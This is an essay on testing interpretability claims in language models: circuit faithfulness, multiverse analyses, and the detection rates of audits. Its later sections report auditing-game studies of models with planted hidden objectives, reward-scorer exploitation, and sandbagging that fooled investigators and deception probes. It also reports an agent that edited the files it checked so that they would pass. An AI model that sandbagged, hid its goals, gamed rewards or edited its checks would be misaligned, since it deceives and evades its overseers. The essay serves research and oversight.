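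One weakness of these correlations is that ROME's scores varied little across layers, which left little for tracing to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they report the same result for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

The high scores are also a problem for the original argument, because an edit that works in almost any layer would have worked at layer 6 wherever the model stored the fact. Successful editing was therefore never a severe test of location. The 2022 comparison between layers was a better test because it could have come out differently. But it used averages, which cannot show that tracing is right about any particular fact.

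Makelov and colleagues suggest why editing works so widely. They show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP, at least in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's score, which had been near its maximum in many cases, fell below 0.001. So an edit may succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

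Hase and colleagues refuted the assumption that tracing a fact shows where best to edit it, at least for the models and methods they tested. They also removed the support that successful edits had seemed to give to claims about storage. They did not refute the claim that middle-layer MLPs store facts, or the finding that restoring certain activations brings back the right answer. ROME still changes models' outputs. Hase and colleagues regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is. When they designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing, the tracing effect helped predict success, though much less than the choice of layer did.

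### Testing every part of a circuit

A claim about a whole circuit implies that everything outside it can change without affecting the behaviour. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a demanding test of this, called causal scrubbing. The researcher states which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network, then replaces each part's activations with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent according to the hypothesis. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

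For example, if the S-inhibition heads transmitted only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions would not change the logit difference. Wang and colleagues made a replacement of this kind and the logit difference fell, which counts against the claim that the heads transmit only position.

Causal scrubbing can't detect when a hypothesis includes too much. If the researcher says that every difference matters everywhere, the test has nothing to replace and the hypothesis passes. The full version also takes a lot of compute because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller and colleagues note.

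Testing an algorithm one step at a time takes less work but can miss errors that build up. If each of ten steps is correct on 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, all ten are correct on only about 60%. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires two kinds of replacement. The researcher first replaces each step of the network on its own with the corresponding step of the proposed algorithm, and then replaces everything up to that step, which allows errors to accumulate.

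### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do the task as well as the full model. On a random prompt, each should have about an even chance of scoring higher than the other.
- **Independence:** the rest of the model should be unable to do the task. With the circuit removed, its scores should be unrelated to those of the intact model.
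- **Minimality:** every connection should be needed. Removing one should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into small networks and four that researchers had found in trained networks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
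| Induction: continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: name the next argument of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than: complete a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The passes in the first two columns are weaker evidence than they look. A circuit passes these tests unless the data show a difference, much as Mayo's water plant "passes" when its sample mean is not significantly above the limit. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit would pass. The failures are more informative, but they don't measure how bad a circuit is, since a circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test.

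Looser tests give a better idea of the size of the problem. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. These results refute the claim that every connection in these circuits is necessary, but not the claim that the circuits contain much of what the tasks need.

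Removing a circuit and measuring the drop in performance proved a poor test by itself. On both GPT-2 tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with those from altered prompts hurt performance less than replacing only the circuit's.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from one way of ablating the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues also tried ablating connections instead of whole heads, using activations from single sentences instead of averages, and ablating at every token instead of only those outside the circuit's stated positions. The score ranged from below 0% to well above 100% across these methods. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

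Some of this variation arises because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the position information the network needs, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, and which one is relevant depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

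A claim such as "this circuit is 87% faithful" therefore can't be tested until the researcher specifies the ablation. The average also hides wide variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found some individual scores far above 100% and others below 0%, which can average out to a respectable score.

The prompts on which a circuit does worst may show what it lacks. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched a million combinations of prompts and replacement activations for the largest differences between circuit and model, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the IOI circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. The greater-than circuit did better,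 with a maximum of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

Some bad cases are due to the replacement prompt rather than the circuit. The replacement activations could come from a prompt about a different place and object, and for the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt. That prompt contained an argument called "file", which the circuit then predicted although the real prompt didn't mention it. These cases still show that something outside the circuit can strongly affect the answer, but they don't show that the circuit would go wrong with more typical replacements.

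### Circuits that lose the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on IOI that a circuit can have a high average score without reproducing any of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits separately on the model's correct and incorrect answers. Under mean ablation, the original IOI circuit matched 99.5% of the correct answers but only 15.2% of the errors. Choosing between the two names at random would have matched about half the errors. Three circuits found by automated methods matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of them.

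To see what was missing, the researchers searched for omitted heads whose restoration would bring back the errors. Their extended circuit added 63 combinations of head and token position. They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong:

| Circuit | Model's errors reproduced | Model's correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original IOI circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
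| Original with restored heads | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The bias is a useful control because any change that makes a circuit choose the wrong name more often will reproduce some errors. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. The restored heads did much better than either the bias or the random extensions, so they carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

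Part of that information comes from the sentence's object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced and replaced what the added heads read from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases. This fits the finding about kisses and necklaces, and it narrows the original claim. The three-step algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses only names, so it may describe how GPT-2 small usually gets the answer right, but it can't explain why the model errs on one object and not another.

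A circuit can preserve the model's errors. One automated method found a docstring circuit that reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Models also tend to err when two answers have similar scores, which is when a small disturbance can change the choice. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins narrowed the gap in how well circuits reproduced them on several other tasks, but the gap remained for every IOI circuit. A circuit could also reproduce errors by the wrong mechanism, so Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test.

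### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same automated method for the same task. They called one circuit better if it matched the intact model's answers more often on new prompts (for the greater-than task, if it gave a valid year more often). On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

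Many of these reversals were between circuits of nearly equal quality. For each method, the worse circuit matched the model only one or two percentage points less often on average, and each score came from just 100 prompts, so chance probably explains some of the reversals. The measure of quality also involves ablation, since a circuit can't run without replacement inputs. Zero ablation produced the more serious reversals. In a separate experiment with edited versions of the greater-than circuit, faithfulness under zero ablation was higher for the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the worse circuit matched the model 25.5 percentage points less often on average. When the replacement inputs were activations from other prompts, faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit in only 4.4% of pairs.

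Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything around it is replaced. They selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, and the same restoration also worked on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs and counting how often it reverses them would provide a baseline.

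### Results that would count against a claim

An intervention may contradict a claim's prediction, or it may show that a result that seemed to support the claim would have occurred even if the claim were false. In the second case, the claim is left unsupported but not refuted.

| Intervention | Claim | Result that would count against it | Other possible reason for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate a component | The behaviour depends on it | The behaviour does not change | Backup components took over |
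| Patch a whole component | It carries a certain variable | The output does not follow the variable's new value | The signal is spread over several components |
| Patch along a trained direction | The network uses this direction | The effect needs the disconnected part, or is as large with random weights or scrambled labels | The null kept some of the real signal |
| Steer with a direction | The direction controls the behaviour | The behaviour does not shift at strengths within the normal range | Later components compensated |
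| Edit one layer | That layer stores the fact | Edits work as well in other layers, which removes the support | Several layers store the fact |
| Scrub what should not matter | The hypothesis includes everything that matters | Performance falls | The replacements combined into unnatural activations |
| Run the circuit alone | The circuit explains the behaviour | It loses the model's errors or diverges on ordinary prompts | The ablation removed something outside the stated task |
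| Remove the circuit | Nothing else does the task | The rest of the model still does it | The replacement activations contained the answer |

The prediction should include a size as well as a direction. The coset account of the permutation networks predicted only directions, which is why networks without cosets could pass the same tests. A researcher who claims that a head supplies most of a signal could predict that patching the head will remove at least half of the logit difference on new prompts. The researcher could also predict that it will remove less than a tenth when the replacement comes from a sentence with the same value of that signal. A 20% effect in the first test would then count against the claim, even if it were statistically significant.

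## Selection: search, settings and the analyst's choices

A precise prediction that comes true is weak evidence if the researcher made many predictions and published only that one. Suppose a test passes 5% of false claims, and a researcher applies it to 1,000 features that play no part in the behaviour under study. About 50 will pass. Each test is sound, but any of the 50 would look like a discovery if the researcher reported it alone.

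Putting one claim through many analyses also makes the test less severe. If the claim is false and 20 independent analyses each have a 5% false-pass rate, the chance that it fails all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A researcher who would have reported any pass has therefore tested the claim with a severity of about 0.36, compared with 0.95 for a single analysis. Real analyses usually share prompts and code, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the loss of severity is smaller.

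The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 20 analyses, each must meet a 0.25% standard, and the chance of any false pass stays at or below 5% even if the analyses are related. With 1,000 features, the standard becomes 0.005%, and the test would miss many real features. Researchers who scan that many often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of passes that are false. That share was about 85% in the earlier example of 10,000 claims, where 495 of the 585 that passed were false.

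Both corrections require knowing the number of tests. Features are easy to count, but the settings a researcher might have used are much harder to count because papers rarely list them.

### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Psychologists deal with this problem through multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a common form, the specification curve, which plots the results in order and shows the choices behind each one.

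Mahale applied the method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The study covered seven kinds of choice, with every option taken from a published implementation:

- the objective used to score the network's connections
- the ablation method
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations
- the metric used to evaluate a circuit
- the threshold that decides how large the circuit will be
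- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which decides which prompts the analyst samples

Mahale fixed the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The plan had 18,480 combinations. An error in the software library made one scoring objective crash every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

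A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28.5%. Two randomly chosen analyses would disagree about 73.2% of the time (1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the nine possible statements). The highest possible rate with nine statements is about 89%.

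The circuits themselves had little in common, with the median pair sharing 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit.

Mahale then worked out how much disagreement would remain if every analyst made the same choice on one point:

| What all analysts hold fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
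| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Fixing the seed barely changes the disagreement, so it does not come from chance differences between samples of prompts, and larger samples would not have removed it. Circuit size affects the disagreement most. In this study, size resulted from the other choices, but analysts could agree on a number of connections in advance if they could find a reason to prefer one number over another.

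The 73.2% therefore overstates how much analysts disagree about where the behaviour occurs. When Mahale removed size from the statement as well as holding it fixed, 27.1% of pairs still named different layers. The result also depends on which analyses were discarded. One metric lost almost none and the other three lost 63% to 78%, so over half of the surviving claims come from a single metric.

The discovered circuits are not arbitrary either. Among them, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% among random circuits of equal size. When size was not matched, the random circuits looked more stable (67.7% against 73.2%), but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP and so always produces the same statement.

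The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

### When a claim is stable enough to file

Mahale wants regulators to be able to use interpretability evidence without having to decide which settings are correct. Besides requiring documentation, the AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale proposes that a claim about a circuit should count as "filable" only if enough defensible analyses lead to it:

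π\* ≥ 1 − α

π\* is the share of analyses that produce the most common statement, and α is the share of dissenting analyses the regulator will tolerate. The company would list the choices a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then report both π\* and the rate of disagreement, along with the number of analyses it had discarded. The rule is a proposal, not part of the Act.

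The IOI claim fails by a wide margin. At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement would have to come from 80% of the analyses, and it comes from 41.1%. Even 80% would be a modest standard, because at exactly that share two randomly chosen analysts would still disagree between 32% and 36% of the time, depending on how the remaining analyses are divided.

A statement can score well under the rule without being true, because the rule measures only agreement. In Mahale's data, every discovered circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did every random circuit of that size. A company that considered only circuits that large would reach a π\* of 100%, so the regulator would also need to see π\* for random circuits. A company could also raise π\* by leaving out options that tend to disagree, so someone else would have to check its list of options.

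### Different circuits, one computation

The main objection to studies of this kind is that two circuits can look different and do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from 75 circuits in five Pythia models. In its word-copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, then has to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. From each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

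Circuits from the same band of word frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which suggested that they were specialised by frequency. To test this, the researchers added each band's own connections to a core shared by all the circuits. If the specialisation were real, these connections should have helped mainly with words in their own band, but accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much. The researchers call this pattern phantom specialisation. The same analysis did detect separate mechanisms in small networks trained to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, so it can detect such a difference.

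Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits by penalising overlap with those already found. They found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 that overlapped by only 4.1%, yet each chose the right name every time. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that two circuits behave differently.

Mahale replied by measuring what the circuits do. If they were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but some of that agreement is expected by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement.

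This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they reflect different mechanisms. About a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance if the choice was between two names. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger, more accurate circuits, but a circuit's errors can depend on the replacement activations it receives, and those varied between analyses. The Pythia study kept the extraction method fixed, and nearly all its circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Both results could be correct for the circuits each study examined.

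The objection would not justify the filed statement. If many circuits perform the same computation, "the behaviour depends mainly on early layers" describes only the circuit the analyst happened to find, so the company could file only what the circuits have in common.

### Deciding in advance

A researcher who fixes the passing threshold, the settings and the number of attempts before seeing results cannot choose them to suit the outcome. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) sets four thresholds for claims about a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One required the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the proposed algorithm to be below 0.0001. The result was 1.74 times that limit, and McCann reports it as a failure. Without the threshold, McCann could easily have described the match as close.

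The other three thresholds show that preregistration does not make a test severe. McCann built the final description of the model from the model's own weights, so comparing the weights could only give a difference of zero. The two causal thresholds required the predicted effects of removing components to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99. McCann's first prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. Its replacement passed, but its predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges that these passes only confirm that the calculations work. The same thresholds could be missed on networks trained separately from the first, and they were, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

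Held-out data help when a researcher can't choose the settings in advance. Bayat Makou and colleagues split each set of 1,500 examples into 70% for finding circuits, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They compared 11 pruning thresholds on the validation examples from the control condition, chose one for each model, and used the test examples only to evaluate the finished circuits. In the earlier example, a researcher could try 20 settings on validation data and run only the best one on the test data. If the false passes came from chance patterns in the data, the false-pass rate would return to 5%.

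A held-out test set works only once, because a researcher who returns to it after each failure turns it into validation data. New examples also don't expose an error built into the method. If a probe can decode a property from random networks, it will do so again on new sentences.

### Scanning thousands of features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. The method trains one classifier on the real features and the knockoffs together, then gives each feature j a score:

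Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

Here βⱼ is the weight the classifier gives the feature, and β̃ⱼ is the weight it gives the knockoff. An inert feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. So the number of features that lose by at least some margin t gives an estimate of how many inert ones win by that margin. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

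where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tested 512 SAE features from Pythia-70M for information about whether film reviews were positive. With the target false discovery rate (q) at 10%, 129 features passed by scoring higher than their knockoffs by a large enough margin. For that many to pass, at most 11 features can have scored lower than their knockoffs by the same margin or more.

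The 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. The 10% also depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which only roughly matches SAE features because they are often exactly zero. The 512 were the most active of 32,768 features, so the result doesn't cover rarer ones. As with a probe, a pass does not show that the model uses the feature. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal does not follow, because a feature that carries signal can still miss the threshold.

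### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often watch an evaluation as it runs and stop once the score is high enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, because each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with a probability of at least 95%. The researcher can then check after every prompt and stop at any time.

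One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% error among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1, the usual interval after n prompts is the average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the allowed error. After 2,000 prompts with δ at 5%, that is about 0.03. Giving the nth look an error of only 6δ/(π²n²) keeps the total over all looks at 5%, and widens the interval to about 0.07.

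A more efficient method tests each possible value of the true average by betting against it. If the value is correct, a gambler betting against it has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, the same limit that applies to Bayes factors. The interval contains every value against which the gambler has not yet multiplied the stake by 20. After 2,000 prompts on the IOI task, the interval extended only about 0.005 either side of its midpoint.

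Asiaee used this method to measure how much of GPT-2 small's correct behaviour returns when a circuit's activations are copied from an intact prompt into an altered one. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 prompts were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 90%. But a circuit of three name-mover heads met the same standard with 110 prompts, so the certificate offers little reason to prefer either circuit. Asiaee says the method deals with sampling error but does not show whether the metric captures the mechanism. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best also has to correct for the number tested.

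### Circuits that change with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the prompts change. They used EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They bootstrapped the original dataset, sampling from it with replacement to make 100 new ones, and reran the whole search on each. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average.

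With newly generated prompts or paraphrases, the overlap was about 80%. Resampling the original prompts gave a lower overlap, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections in one Llama model, and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gave almost no reason to choose between them.

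Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also want researchers to report if a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data or a better estimator may remove instability, but no amount of data will single out one circuit if several really fit equally well.

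In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) remove the unstable parts of a circuit. They delete examples at random, use the rest to find a circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the final circuit only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. But they chose the best settings separately for each language task, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere.

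The certificate states how many examples someone could add, remove or replace without changing any certified decision:

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

Here τ is the required share of the votes, p is the chance of deleting each example, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the main experiments on images, τ was 0.95 and p was 0.6, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. With the same τ, protecting against 59 changes would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

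The guarantee covers only the data, so a certified circuit could still change completely under another metric. In Mahale's study, the metric accounted for far more of the disagreement than sampling different prompts, which accounted for almost none.

### Rerunning published work

All these methods assume that researchers report what they did. Rerunning the code is one way to check. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that rerun an interpretability project, repeat its experiments without seeing the report, and test whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people.

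More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a problem such as a conclusion that did not match the evidence. These figures do not measure the share of false findings. Many of the failures were missing packages or code that crashed, most of the projects were not by human researchers, and a project counted as failing a check if it failed in any of three runs.

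One project's report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. It did not mention that the code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset the correlation was 0.72, so the selection happened to make the result look worse. Another report said the evidence "strongly supports" an IOI circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had missed. In early trials it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Rerunning an analysis also can't reveal others that the researcher tried and deleted.

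AI agents also make selection easier, since they can run thousands of analyses and return the most attractive one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends that every AI-generated analysis come with a specification curve and the exact prompts given to the agents. Running many analyses can also strengthen a claim. In one of the study's cases, the agents' estimates clustered around the original human estimate, and none of the undocumented choices they found changed the conclusion.

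### When searching freely is proper

These safeguards are unnecessary if a search is used only to decide what to test next. Nobody could have named the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in advance, so requiring a preregistered list would have prevented the discovery. A false lead at this stage wastes the time spent testing it.

Researchers can also search freely when they aim to refute a claim. A single reproducible mismatch refutes the claim that a circuit always matches the model, even if it took a million attempts to find. But it does not show how common mismatches are. To estimate that, researchers have to sample prompts at random or correct for having concentrated on difficult ones.

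A label should make clear that a result came from a free search. For the best of 1,000 features, a researcher should write "Feature 812 had the highest score of 1,000 features on these reviews; about 50 would have passed by chance, and we have not tested it on new data" rather than "Feature 812 represents sentiment". For a circuit, the label should name the method, metric, ablation and size rule, and say "a circuit" instead of "the circuit". The researcher can drop the label once the claim has passed a test on new data with every setting fixed in advance. If the claim fails, the researcher should publish the failure along with the original result.

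## Claims of absence and the detection rate of a search

Many safety claims rest on searches that found nothing. A developer might report that auditors found no hidden objective in a model, or that no deception feature was active during a test. By Mayo's rule for non-significant results, such a report is only as strong as the search's chance of finding the mechanism if it were present. The severity of a claim of absence is therefore the search's detection rate, and the false-pass rate is the share of mechanisms that the search misses.

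Suppose a search finds 60% of the mechanisms that researchers plant in test networks and never raises a false alarm. The researchers run it on a new network and find nothing. The claim that the network lacks the mechanism then has a severity of 0.6. If they had put the chance of its presence at 10%, then out of 1,000 such networks, 100 would have the mechanism, and the search would miss it in 40 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 networks without the mechanism. The mechanism would therefore be present in 40 of the 940 networks where the search finds nothing, so the researchers should lower their estimate from 10% to about 4%.

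With a prior probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the formula is:

Pr(present, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection rate | Chance of presence left from a 10% prior | Chance left from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

The table assumes no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 20% would raise the 4% only to about 5%, but it would make the search much less useful. At the extreme, a search that flags every network has a detection rate of 100% but can never support a claim of absence.

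Running a second search with the same detection rate raises the severity to 0.84 if the two searches' misses are independent. Two searches that use the same SAE probably miss many of the same mechanisms, so the second may add very little.

The detection rate is an estimate and, like a false-pass rate, is imprecise when the sample is small. If a search finds all 10 planted mechanisms, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%.

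### Networks with known circuits

To measure a detection rate, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so its users know what every part does. Miller and colleagues discussed one such network, which counts letters. But compiled weights look quite unlike trained weights. InterpBench, a later collection, narrows this gap with small transformers trained to implement circuits chosen in advance.

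*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models, mostly to see which methods are better. One part of it scores methods that find circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, explains that the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This score is not a detection rate, because a faithful circuit can still leave out a parallel mechanism.

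The other part of the benchmark is closer to the test a claim of absence requires. The researcher knows that a task depends on some variable, and the method has to locate that variable in the activations well enough for interventions to have the predicted effects. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. If SAE features have no advantage when the researcher knows which variable to look for, an inactive "deception" feature is weak evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone. Methods with nonlinear components improved substantially on earlier results in the competition, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason to check how much of the improvement came from the map.

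All these tests start from a behaviour the researcher can see, but someone looking for a hidden objective does not know which behaviour to explain.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. Four attempts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a true rate as low as 25% would give at least three successes about one time in 20. All four teams also examined the same model, so their success may not carry over to other objectives.

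Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents that describe it. Combining these with two methods of training the models not to confess gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

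| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw-text prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools helped in only one of the four training conditions. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering did harm partly because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

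SAEs made a large difference in some cases. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools. In another model, the SAE surfaced features about the format of programming problems, which were direct evidence of a planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests. The agent still asked generic questions and missed the habit. A tool's detection rate therefore depends on who uses it, and a laboratory test of the tool alone can overstate what an audit would find.

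These success rates also overstate the detection rate of a real audit. Every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the study could not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned the original Llama 3.3 70B about four of the same behaviours, and it falsely admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. An auditor who discounted such admissions to avoid false alarms would also discount some true ones.

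### Games on concealed ability

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that did include harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, wanted to know whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. The red team prepared five models:

- **Cedar** imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password.
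- **Oak** underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual formatting.
- **Baobab** was harmless but overused double negatives.
- **Maple** was harmless but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
- **Yew** was a small, harmless model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger than it was.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rightly suspected Oak, but they also suspected all three harmless models and called Cedar, the other sandbagger, "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model. The team had done better in a trial game, where the red team had created the sandbaggers using instructions to underperform and had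 given the harmless models no odd habits.

The blue team also had linear probes for deception. On Cedar, the probes gave elevated scores across many tests, even though the transcripts contained no clue. Later analysis showed that the scores were lower when the password unlocked Cedar's full ability, which is good evidence that the probes tracked something related to sandbagging. But the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and they gave no useful signal on Oak. The team couldn't tell which results to trust, so it largely ignored the probes.

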